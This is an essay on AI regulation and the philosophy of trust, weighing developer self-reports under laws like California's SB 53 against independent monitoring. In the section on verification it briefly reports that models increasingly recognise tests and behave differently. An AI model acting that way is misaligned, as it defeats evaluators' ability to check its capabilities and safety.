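# Can AI Regulators Trust Developers' Self-Reports, or Must They Monitor?

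## What AI developers tell regulators, and the question about trust

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and automated programmers. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws about the most serious risks of these models, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that their developers can no longer control. The officials who apply these laws learn most of what they know about the risks from the companies' self-reports. A self-report is a statement about a developer's models, risks, incidents or safety practices that the developer prepares and gives to a regulator or the public.

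Regulators have to act on developers' self-reports because they have little else to go on, but this doesn't necessarily mean they trust the developers. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way, for whatever reason. People rely on lifts and train timetables as well as on each other. Many philosophers think trust requires more than reliance, and on several accounts it requires, among other things, that each side knows about the dependence. Whether regulators trust developers or only rely on them affects how much outside checking they need and whether that checking could do harm.

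### Developers and regulators

No single agency supervises frontier AI, so "regulator" is a loose term here. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a broad, adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives a comparable role to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

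The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

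### Why the regulators know less

An official who doubts a manufacturer's claims about a toaster can buy one and take it apart, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies can afford to check claims about a frontier model by repeating its training. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) projects that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate.

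Developers also hold the records of which data went into a model, what safety problems turned up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this information. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting their intellectual property and the model's security, but add that withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed data. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on openness, using reports that the developers themselves submitted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the average scores: 34% for openness about training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for what happens after release.

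Models that a company keeps for its own use are even harder for regulators to see, and they may matter most, since leading companies run more capable systems in-house than any they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in the law. To show that a statute covers a system, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into the system, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the statute applies. New York partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement about themselves before they operate in the state, but California keeps no such register.

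Most of the people who could make sense of the records work for the companies that hold them, partly because the companies pay better. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns of what he calls information capture. A company can bury officials in technical detail or give them only selected evidence, and officials without their own experts will not be able to tell. His example is Boeing, which was allowed to certify much of its own work. He holds that arrangement partly responsible for the 737 MAX disasters.

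*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also discusses aviation, but as a model to copy, because aviation regulators have the power to carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. Both descriptions can be true. If they are, a legal right to inspect is not enough to remove the disadvantage, because someone on the public side must also be able to understand what the inspections show.

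### What the companies report

Most of what reaches officials takes one of four forms:

- A safety framework is a company's published plan for spotting dangerous capabilities in its models and for responding to them; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025.
- A model or system report, often called a model card or system card, comes out with a new model and describes its intended uses and, for the largest developers under SB 53, the results of risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.
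- A summary of risk assessments, in the SB 53 version, goes privately to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and concerns catastrophic risks from models that the company uses internally.
- An incident report tells the authorities about something that has already gone wrong, such as a loss of control that injured someone.

The office runs a confidential portal for the summaries and incident reports (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Anyone can read the frameworks and model reports, except for passages a company has redacted. For all four kinds of document, the company decides which tests to run, or at least how to describe them, and its own staff write the text. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

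### Reporting, verifying and monitoring

Verification and monitoring are alternatives to self-reporting, and people often confuse the two. Verification means testing a particular claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. Monitoring means ongoing observation of someone's conduct by means that person does not control. For example, a household that reads its own gas meter and sends the number to the supplier is self-reporting. The supplier verifies the reading if it sends someone to check the meter, and monitors the household if it installs a smart meter that tracks gas use hour by hour.

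Either of these is an independent check as long as the household doesn't run the body that does the checking and can't silence it. A reading by a cousin whom the householder pays, and who will keep quiet on request, is not independent, even if the cousin is careful and honest.

The comparison makes the job look easier than it is, because a gas meter measures one agreed quantity and no instrument does that for the danger of an AI model. Current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, according to Bengio and colleagues, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. An honest developer or an independent evaluator can therefore submit a report that is wrong. Doubts about a self-report may concern the company's honesty or its knowledge, and an argument about trust has to distinguish the two.

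### "Trust but verify"

"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. It came into AI policy after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have subjected the largest developers to outside safety audits (SB 1047). Newsom then convened a group of scholars to work out a policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) in its analysis of SB 53. In the group's California Report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues base their principles on an ethos of "trust but verify".

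Bommasani and colleagues argue largely from history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In both industries, the firms that knew most about a danger also had the most to lose from disclosing it. From the energy case, Bommasani and colleagues drew the maxim "Trust expertise, but verify claims through third-party evaluation". They say they do not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers, many of which have themselves called for transparency. The cases show that an industry can behave this way, but they don't show that AI developers do.

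SB 53, a compromise, followed in September 2025. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), characterised it as transparency rather than regulatory control. A year later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to putting the law into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer and the slogan as its title. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law "trusts" frontier companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim.

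Critics have mostly objected to the second half. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must wait for press stories, whistleblowers or the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. California has since moved some way towards the critics' position. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". In November Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens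 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

The first half of the slogan, "trust", is at least as unclear. In the Carnegie account, the word must refer to something legislators or officials do, since a statute cannot trust anyone, and it describes their leaving the companies to write the plans. A legislature might do this because it believes the companies act in good faith or because nobody else can write the plans, and the law would read the same either way. The California maxim is narrower because it is about trusting expertise. A regulator can be confident that companies know the facts without being confident that they will share them, as the tobacco case shows. SB 53's preamble uses the word in another way, in the phrase "public trust in these technologies", to mean the public's confidence in AI. None of this settles whether a regulator who acts on a developer's self-report is trusting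 the developer or only relying on it.

### The argument for monitoring, and the case against

One argument runs from that distinction to a practical conclusion:

1. Trust, unlike reliance, requires that both sides know of the dependence and that the truster expects this knowledge to move the trusted party.
2. Present arrangements between regulators and frontier developers do not produce this.
3. So regulators rely on developers' self-reports and do not trust them.
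4. Relying on a party with a stake in the answer is justified only if someone checks its reports.
5. So regulators need monitoring and independent checks.

The premises come from several fields that are seldom studied together. Step 1 is a disputed thesis in the philosophy of trust. Step 2 is a claim about particular laws and agreements, so a new statute could make it false. Step 4 belongs to the study of regulation and the economics of disclosure, where researchers have long studied when to believe an interested party.

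Steps 1 to 3 rule out trust as a reason for regulators to inspect developers less, by denying that regulators are in a position to truly trust them. These steps make a difference only if trust, where it exists, can partly replace checking. Without them, someone who accepts step 4 might still think that step 5 follows directly, since developers plainly have a stake in what they report.

The opposing view starts from the premise that no legislature could list many of the things a regulator most needs to hear, such as an odd test result or an engineer's private doubt about a safeguard. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as actual harms, but SB 53 requires reports only of grave events, a bar that CalMatters calls high. The law encourages companies to disclose more, but they choose whether to do so.

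On this view, people make such offers to officials who treat them as honest, and stop when officials treat them as suspects. A company that feels watched will have its lawyers read every sentence, put less in writing and answer only the question asked. Monitoring then gives the regulator more data about whatever the monitors thought to look for, but the regulator loses the candour it relied on for everything else. Someone who holds this view can accept steps 1 to 3 as they stand. They would see regulators' current distrust of developers as a fault in the relationship, which regulators should repair by dealing with companies in a way that invites frankness, and constant inspection would make that harder.

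## How trust differs from relying on someone

Suppose a government agency can test a new AI model before release. The developer reports that the model is safe, the agency allows the release without a test, and the report proves false. The agency relied on the developer. Whether it also trusted the developer depends on what trust adds to reliance, and philosophers disagree about that.

Many philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance start from how people react when things go wrong. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), takes up the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have felt disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. A friend who passes on a secret, however, betrays the person who confided it. On this view, only trust can end in betrayal, and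 an account of trust should explain why.

### Goodwill, self-interest and fear

According to Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill towards us, not merely on their habits, their fears or motives that have nothing to do with us. We often depend on people in both ways. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper to guard his food against poisoners because he cares about profit, and also trust him to want them unharmed.

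By this test, the agency trusted the developer if it counted on the company to care about the agency or the people whose safety was at stake. It could then call the false report a betrayal. If the officials reasoned only that no company would risk the penalty for a false statement, they relied on the company's fear, and they are entitled to feel disappointed but not betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but he cannot betray them if they know his reasons. Laws such as SB 53, which forbids materially false statements, give officials a similar reason to believe self-reports, though the shopkeeper example shows that they may also have a better one.

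Critics of Baier point out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The philosopher Karen Jones noticed another gap in Baier's account. People sometimes don't want others to trust them, and since they can hardly object to being thought kind, they must object to being counted on. Jones therefore defines trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with a confident expectation that, when the need arises, she will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her" (quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, 2025). *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that someone who lends a neighbour garden tools can have this optimism without a settled belief that the tools will come back.

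For the agency to have trusted the developer in Jones's sense, its officials must have expected their dependence on the developer's report to be part of the developer's reason for taking care. If they did, and the developer ignored their dependence, it can be said to have betrayed them. But a developer that assumes the agency tests everything itself doesn't know that officials depend on its report, so their dependence can't motivate it. Jones's view is therefore close to the first step of the argument for monitoring, that trust requires both sides to know of the dependence. Baier rejects that requirement. She allows that people can be trusted without knowing it, though she suggests that proper trust would survive if both parties became conscious of it.

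The political theorist Russell Hardin requires less than goodwill for trust. In the key passage of his 2002 book, reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he writes that one party trusts another if it thinks the other values their continuing relationship and so has its own reasons to take the first party's interests seriously. He calls this encapsulated interest. Kant's neighbours did not trust him in this sense, since he did not have their interests at heart when he took his walk. The agency may well have trusted the developer. A developer that will bring next year's model to the same officials has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and if they believed its report for that reason, they trusted it in Hardin's sense.

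Paul Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, objects that such trust lasts only as long as the relationship. If both sides know which dealing will be their last, the developer has no reason to be honest in it. The developer then has no reason to be honest in the dealing before that, and so on back to the first. Faulkner also notes that Hardin's truster makes no judgement about how the other party ought to behave. The officials would learn from the false report that they had misread the company's incentives, which is disappointing but hard to call a betrayal.

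Even Hardin doesn't count every case of relying on someone's interests as trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites his example of a gunman who knows that his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but who doesn't trust the victim. A regulator that threatens a company with a ruinous penalty might similarly be relying on the company without trusting it.

### Expectations and commitments

Richard Holton looks at the truster's attitude instead of the other party's motives. He argues that trusting someone means relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. He imagines a rock climber who can take either a partner's hand or the rope and thinks them equally safe. Taking the hand, unlike taking the rope, is an act of trust and moves the relationship forward a little. On this account, the officials trusted the developer if they were ready to take a false report as a wrong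 done to them. They merely relied on the developer if they expected some false reports, as an engineer expects some faulty readings from a sensor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that Holton's account does not explain what would justify the feeling of betrayal.

Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Predictive trust is reliance plus the belief that the other party will do what it is relied on to do. In affective trust, the truster also thinks that the other party ought to do it, and will do it for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. The agency had predictive trust, because it believed the report and acted on it. So the claim that regulators rely on developers without trusting them can only be about affective trust or something like it. A Californian official who says "trust but verify" may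 mean only predictive trust.

Affective trust is harder to establish, partly because Faulkner thinks that trust has to be willing. His examples are of people who drop their guard, such as a car owner who is told the car needs a lot of work and doesn't get a second quote. An agency that has the staff and equipment to run a test but decides against it resembles the car owner. An agency without them is more like a driver who has broken down outside the only garage for a hundred miles. Few people in government can evaluate a frontier model, so many agencies are probably like the driver, forced to rely on the company however warmly they feel about it.

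On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Suppose a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and a colleague gets into the habit of eating what she leaves. He relies on her, but he has no grounds for complaint if she finishes everything one day. Now suppose the two enjoy eating together, she describes her plans for the next day's lunch, and he says how much he looks forward to it. She has then arguably committed herself, and if he goes hungry he can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

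A self-report to a regulator is about as clear a commitment as companies make, since the developer puts its name to a statement that the law requires to be honest. If the officials recognised this commitment and relied on the developer to keep it, they trusted the developer, and a lie would betray them. Hawley's definition leaves open why the developer keeps its word. Matthew Bennett thinks this is a mistake in *Trusting groups* (2023). He imagines a friend who promises to come to the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to somebody else in the group. She keeps her promise to the first person only by accident, so her turning up is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett therefore requires the truster to expect the other party to act because of the commitment. Under this requirement, officials who expected the truth only because of the penalties no longer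 count as trusting the developer.

On every account of trust except the predictive one, then, the agency could have skipped the test while merely relying on the developer. Whether it trusted the developer depends, on those accounts, on why the officials believed the report or how they would have reacted if it had proved wrong, and the agency's files may record neither.

### Whether companies and agencies can be parties to trust

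Philosophers designed most of these accounts for individuals, but regulators and AI developers are organizations. Jones didn't consider this a great obstacle, because although she held that only things with wills can have goodwill, she understood "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. She contrasted them with machinery, which people can only rely on.

Hawley came to doubt that the distinction between trust and reliance is much use for organisations. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), she argues that people would lose very little by speaking only of groups' reliability. A speaker chooses her words and takes responsibility for their truth, and some philosophers think this gives the listener a special reason to believe her. Hawley compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The people who design, operate and maintain the machine are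 responsible for its accuracy, but none of them vouches for the reading. A safety report that has passed through test engineers, policy staff, lawyers and executives fits this description rather well.

Hawley deals with betrayal in a similar way. Readers of a misleading report can resent the people who contributed to it without knowing their names, just as a householder resents whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. People also don't need a notion of trustworthiness to demand better. Hawley argues that, although nobody can require a friend to be reliable in every way that would be convenient, the public can require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in the ways that matter to it. A law on self-reports is an attempt to extend that demand to private companies.

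Bennett answers with an example close to the regulator's position. A resident hears that a local factory is polluting the water. She can take the company at its word, study the evidence in its reports to the environmental regulator, or have someone test the waste water. The company can mislead her through its choice of words, a risk she avoids by having the water tested. Bennett also argues that confidence in an organisation is more than confidence in its members. It can survive a change of staff, and a person who thinks well of everybody in an office may still expect its bureaucracy to get in the way. In Bennett's view, an organisation is a proper object of trust if it can make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons that others give it. Companies make commitments whenever they sign contracts or take on regulated work.

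Bennett is more convincing on the comparison with machines, because a machine gains nothing from a false reading. But a company that can choose its words can also lie, so this ability shows that a company can be untrustworthy more clearly than it shows that anyone should trust it. The resident who can afford to test the water does not have to decide whether to trust the company. Bennett also concedes to Hawley that the anger of people harmed by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill may not be the kind that one person feels at another's betrayal, since BP's negligence may have come from incompetence or cost-cutting, without any personal slight to them. If so, an agency could trust a developer and still be wrong to feel betrayed by it.

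If companies have nothing but incentives, we could still trust them in Hardin's sense, which is a belief about the other party's interests, but not in Baier's. Bennett gives the example of someone who dislikes drug companies' profit motive but relied on it to produce a Covid vaccine quickly. This person can sensibly say that they relied on the companies but did not trust them.

Matthew Clark's doctoral thesis, *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness* (2024), argues that a business's incentives often work against trustworthiness but do not rule it out in principle. A business needs a surplus to survive, so it will often put economic reasons ahead of its obligations to the people it has invited to rely on it. To be trustworthy, it would have to give those obligations much more weight than businesses now do, make that outlook difficult to reverse, and have investors and leaders who accept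 it. Clark thinks that some businesses probably manage this, but that the large and powerful ones, whose trustworthiness would matter most, are unlikely to. If society will not reform them, Clark concludes, it should move away from regulation that depends on trust.

The idea of trust is also awkward to apply to an agency. An agency has no feelings, so Holton's readiness to feel betrayed would have to belong to its officials. It is easier to say that an agency believes a developer has made a commitment, because the agency can record that belief as the reason for a decision. *Finding Trust in Government* reports Hardin's view that most citizens of a large modern society cannot trust their government at all, because he takes trust to be a belief about what is in the other party's interest. Officials who deal with a few developers year after year are better placed than the average citizen to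 form such a belief.

### Honesty and competence

One party usually trusts another to do something in particular. The agency might trust a developer to say what it believes about a model and still doubt that the developer knows what the model can do. Jones's definition of trust includes optimism about the other party's competence, so on her account the agency trusts the developer's honesty but not its safety report.

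In *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes an exercise used by some psychotherapists in which a patient falls backwards into the arms of another patient. In her example, the catcher sincerely says "Trust me!" but cannot hold the weight. A developer may likewise be sincere but wrong when it runs the standard tests, finds no problems and reports that its model is safe, because current tests are unreliable.

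Even a sincere speaker can be at fault, though. If the catcher rightly fears that he is too weak, he should not say "Trust me!", and a developer whose tests merely failed to find a danger should not report that there is none. According to the abstract of a talk at the AAP 2026 Conference (2026), a philosophers' meeting, people react more strongly to bad motivation than to incompetence, and they speak of resentment and betrayal when the trusted party was untruthful or took too little care. By this account, the agency could feel betrayed by a developer that lied, and perhaps by one that claimed more than its evidence supported, while an honest mistake after proper tests would call only for disappointment.

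With frontier models, a developer's incompetence may be harder to remedy than its ill will. Baier remarks the opposite about a father who fails to catch his small son at a swimming pool. A company can decide to be honest, and penalties may encourage it to, but finding out what its model can do takes more than a decision. Often the best available remedy for ignorance is a second team with different ideas about where to look. A regulator would have reason to ask for one even if it were certain of the company's goodwill.

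### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The distinction between trust and reliance might seem to be only about words. Hawley concedes that everyday language does not mark it consistently, and people say they trust their car to start. If two agencies are equally confident in a report, it may not seem to matter which of them can properly call that confidence "trust".

The objection is partly right. If everyone agreed to say "predictive trust" and "affective trust", much of the disagreement about the word would go away. But an agency that expects honesty because of penalties should still watch for different things than one that counts on a company's commitment. An agency relying on penalties should be less confident when the enforcement office loses its budget, even if the company has not changed. If the company quietly drops a safety promise that no law required, an agency relying on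 its commitment should lose confidence, even if the penalties are as high as ever.

The two agencies can also expect to hear different things. Baier stresses that when we trust people, we let them decide how best to look after what matters to us. She contrasts this with a man who has given his bank a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday. The recipient can count on the flowers, but she would be speaking ironically if she said she trusted him to remember. A quarterly summary of risks that the law requires is something like the standing order. Penalties can make the company deliver it on time, but officials who also hope to be told things the law doesn't require are depending on the company's judgement and goodwill. They need grounds for thinking it has both.

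If a company files a false report, an agency that relied on the company's incentives should change those incentives or its estimate of them. An agency that trusted the company is also owed something, as the hungry colleague is owed an apology, and must work out what the company would have to do to regain the agency's trust.

An agency that merely relies on developers can test every claim they make and lose only time, money and perhaps some cooperation. It is in the position of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his daily walks and would not have wronged him by buying a clock. If an agency trusts developers, testing their claims could also damage that trust.

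## What regulator and developer must know about each other

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the philosopher Philip Pettit gave an influential version of the claim that trust requires both sides to know that one is relying on the other. He argued that people can have good reason to trust someone even without evidence that the person is trustworthy, because letting someone see that you are relying on them may give them a reason not to let you down. A regulator that can't check a developer's reports might hope for the same effect, but it can't expect this from a developer that doesn't know the regulator is relying on it.

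### From reliance to trust

A motorist who doesn't know the way into town follows a bus, relying on its driver to keep to the route. Pettit calls this active reliance, because the motorist acts on an assumption about what the driver will do. The driver may not know she is following him. The reliance becomes interactive if he notices her and can see that she knows he has noticed. Even then, he may keep to the route only because the timetable requires it. In Pettit's sense, the motorist trusts him only if she expects him to be more inclined to keep to the route because she is following.

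Graham (2012), in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms*, reproduces Pettit's definition, which has three clauses:

1. I rely on you to do something.
2. You can see that I rely on you.
3. I expect this to give you more reason to do it, as a way of proving reliable.

Pettit calls reliance that satisfies the second clause "manifest". The driver knows that the motorist is relying on him, and he knows the motorist is aware that he knows.

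Manifest reliance is not enough for trust, because people can ignore or exploit a dependence that they know about. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* (Faulkner, 2014) mentions the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A suspect who learns that the other is keeping silent may see that as a reason to confess. An agency makes its reliance manifest when it admits to a developer that it can't test a claim. If its officials expect the company to exploit this, or to carry on as before, they don't trust the company.

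Pettit gives two kinds of reason for expecting something better. The truster may believe that the other person is already trustworthy, out of loyalty, virtue or a prudent wish to keep up a rewarding relationship. Or the truster may count on the other person's desire to be thought well of. In that case, in Pettit's words, the truster "shifts the odds in their own favor" by taking a risk. In Graham's example, Andy wants Lindy to do something, and Lindy wants Andy to think well of her. By openly relying on her, Andy shows that he thinks she won't exploit him. This gives her a new motive to do what he wants, because doing it would confirm his opinion. Andy can foresee this, so he has a reason to rely on her.

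Some experimental evidence fits this. In the Trust Game, an investor can give some or all of a sum, say £100, to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the gift, say by four, and the stranger can send back a share or keep everything. Faulkner reports that people generally cooperate, even though they play only once and know nothing about each other. They may do so because they want to be thought well of, but they may also simply think it fair to share. The game is also weak evidence about how companies behave with billions of dollars at stake.

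Faulkner doubts that Pettit's reason for relying on a stranger, the stranger's desire for a good opinion, is enough. The truster would need to know that this desire outweighs the stranger's other interests, and someone who knows nothing about the stranger can't know that. A regulator does know some of a frontier developer's interests, and they are hardly reassuring. The company may want officials to think well of it, but it also wants to release its model before its competitors do.

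A regulator that makes a show of trust to get better reports may not get them if the company sees through it. Faulkner discusses the essayist Montaigne, who gave a servant full charge of his purse and thought that this obliged the man to be honest. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, Faulkner argues that the servant would have had no such obligation if Montaigne had done it only to make him behave. That may be too strict, since parents sometimes give a teenager an important task in the hope of making her more trustworthy, and this may work even if she guesses the purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this therapeutic trust. But the parents plainly wish her well, whereas the company might conclude only that the regulator was trying to manage it.

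### When showing reliance can work

Pettit expects an act of trust to motivate people only under certain conditions. First, others must be able to see whether the trusted party did what it was trusted to do, since nobody earns a good opinion for something nobody can observe. The trusted party must also care what the truster thinks. There must be examples of trustworthy people, because where everyone is assumed to cheat, relying on somebody looks foolish and doesn't compliment them. Neither side can be at the other's mercy, and nothing else can already be forcing the trusted party to comply.

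Several of these conditions are hard to meet with frontier AI. A developer that plays down a risk may never be found out, because the harm may not happen, and if it does, officials may be unable to trace it to the developer's report. Accurate reporting then does little to improve their opinion of the company. An agency that can't test models itself also largely depends on the developer, so its reliance may show only that it had no choice. Developers probably care what officials think of them, since officials may help write future rules. This makes the desire for a good opinion hard to separate from ordinary self-interest, but Pettit's argument works with either motive.

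### Mutual and common knowledge

The statement that both sides know of the dependence could mean several things, and a little notation keeps them apart. Call the regulator R and the developer D, and let p be the statement that R relies on D's report. E(p) means that R knows p and D knows p. This is mutual knowledge. E(E(p)) means that R and D each know that E(p) is true, so that R knows that D knows p, and D knows that R knows p. Common knowledge, written C(p), is the whole endless series:

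C(p) = E(p), and E(E(p)), and E(E(E(p))), and so on.

A puzzle about two muddy children shows the difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. Both therefore know that at least one face is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because her own face might be clean, and then he would see no mud. Bob is in the same position. If a parent now tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, each already knew this but learns that the other knows it too, and their mutual knowledge becomes common knowledge.

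Philosophers don't all use these terms the same way. Stephen Schiffer's *Meaning* (1972) uses "mutual knowledge" for the endless series, so a philosopher who writes that trust requires mutual knowledge may mean much more than E(p).

Nobody actually thinks an endless series of thoughts, and David Lewis's analysis of common knowledge doesn't require it. His 1969 analysis was the first full philosophical one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. In his version, something both sides can plainly see, such as an announcement at a meeting they both attend, gives each of them reason to believe every statement in the series. They could reach any of these statements by thinking hard enough, but they needn't have done so. Pettit accepts this weaker version for manifest reliance. An earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry mentions other weakened notions, such as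 approximate common knowledge, which may describe more realistically what people know.

### A confidential risk summary

Suppose a developer sends an agency a confidential summary of its risk assessments every quarter, and the agency uses the summary to decide where to send its few inspectors. One quarter the summary describes an internally used model as low-risk, so the inspectors go elsewhere. Here p is the statement that the agency uses the summary to place its inspectors. The agency knows p because this is its own practice.

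At first the developer thinks nobody reads the summary. The employee who compiles it copies most of the previous quarter's text and doesn't chase a colleague for a late test result. She isn't trying to deceive anyone, and she might have been more careful if she had known what depended on it. The agency relies on the developer, but p is not even mutual knowledge, so this gives nobody at the company a reason to take care.

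Then a former official tells the company how the agency uses the summaries. Now both sides know p, so E(p) is true, and the employee may well become more careful. But the agency's officials don't know that the company has found out, so they can't expect its knowledge to improve the summary, and they still don't trust the company in Pettit's sense.

Next, the former official mentions this conversation to the agency. The officials now know that the company knows, so E(E(p)) is true, and they may start to expect better summaries. But the company believes the agency still thinks it doesn't know. If it sends another stale summary, it can expect the officials to blame ignorance and think no worse of it. Its desire for the agency's good opinion therefore gives it little reason to take care.

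The company loses that excuse if an official explains at a meeting how the agency uses the summaries, because everyone in the room then has reason to believe every statement in the series. Letters are less effective, because the agency can't be sure its letter arrived until it gets a reply, and the company can't be sure its reply arrived. In practice, one acknowledged letter is probably enough, since few people would rely on the excuse that they thought the agency hadn't received their reply.

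A bigger practical problem is that a company's knowledge is spread among its staff. The lawyer who attended the meeting may not tell the employee who compiles the summary or the engineers who run the tests that the agency is relying on their work. The agency depends on how careful that employee and those engineers are, so it matters more whether they know this than whether the legal department does.

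Even full common knowledge may not improve the summary. Once a company learns that its summary determines where the inspectors go, it also knows how to keep them away. It may have sent an honest but careless summary when it thought nobody was reading, and may now send a careful but misleading one. Pettit's third clause is therefore needed. The agency trusts the company only if it expects the company to respond to the agency's dependence by getting the summary right.

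### Why an official might believe the summary

Pettit's definition covers relying on people to do anything at all. Faulkner applies similar ideas to testimony, the philosophers' term for telling people things. He starts from a conflict of interest between a hearer who wants the truth and a speaker who wants to influence what the hearer believes. Arnon Keren, in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* by Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012), replies that this conflict is less common than Faulkner thinks. People who share information still have it, unlike those who give away money, so most speakers have no reason to mislead. Keren makes an exception for people such as car dealers, and a developer reporting on its own model is in a similar position.

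On Faulkner's view, a trusting hearer gets past the conflict by a chain of presumptions, which Graham sets out in four steps. An official who trusts the developer's summary would go through them as follows:

1. She believes that the developer recognises that she depends on it for information.
2. She presumes that the developer will therefore recognise that she expects it to be informative, in the sense that she thinks it ought to be.
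3. She presumes that, other things being equal, the developer will be informative because she expects this of it.
4. In trusting the developer, she therefore presumes that it will prove trustworthy.

She can then take the summary at face value. Faulkner thinks people accept these steps in the background when they trust someone, without reciting them to themselves.

Accepting something in this way takes less evidence than believing it. Faulkner describes a man who has arranged to meet his estranged wife after work. She has let him down many times and he has no confidence that she will come, but he puts this out of his mind and gives her the benefit of the doubt. *Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner 2020) traces this willingness ultimately to an optimistic view of the world. Optimism may be a good reason for the husband to wait, but an agency could hardly use it to defend a decision about its inspectors.

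If the developer thinks nobody reads the summary, the official's first belief is false and the later beliefs in the chain are unsupported. Faulkner distinguishes a good case, in which the speaker knows the truth and tells it because the hearer needs it, from a bad case, in which the speaker is lying or doesn't know. The hearer may be unable to tell which case she is in. Faulkner thinks her belief in the bad case is reasonable but unjustified. An official who believes a stale summary is in much the same position. She trusts the developer on Faulkner's account, because she has the right attitude to it and is only mistaken about what it knows, but not on Pettit's definition, because the developer can't see that she relies on it.

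A summary can also let the official down if it is correct only by luck. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, points out that a hearer would feel betrayed on learning that the speaker's correct statement was a wild guess. Officials might feel the same about a company that rated its model low-risk without running the tests, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Several philosophers doubt that the official's trust can give her a good reason to believe the summary. Keren compares Faulkner's presumption to a judge's presumption that a defendant is innocent, which the law requires but which doesn't make innocence any more likely. Edward Hinchman, another contributor to the symposium, agrees with Faulkner that trusting a speaker can make her more reliable. But he thinks that the reason to believe her is then her reliability, just as we believe a repaired clock because it now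 works. Graham similarly argues that the speaker's trustworthiness, not the hearer's trust, solves Faulkner's problem.

These critics seem to be right, at least about agencies. An agency has to justify its decisions to people who may not share its attitude toward the developer, such as a court or the residents of a town that the inspectors didn't visit. It can tell them that the developer knew how much depended on the summary and has responded well to such knowledge before. Even people who don't trust the developer can weigh this evidence.

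### Trust that the other party doesn't know about

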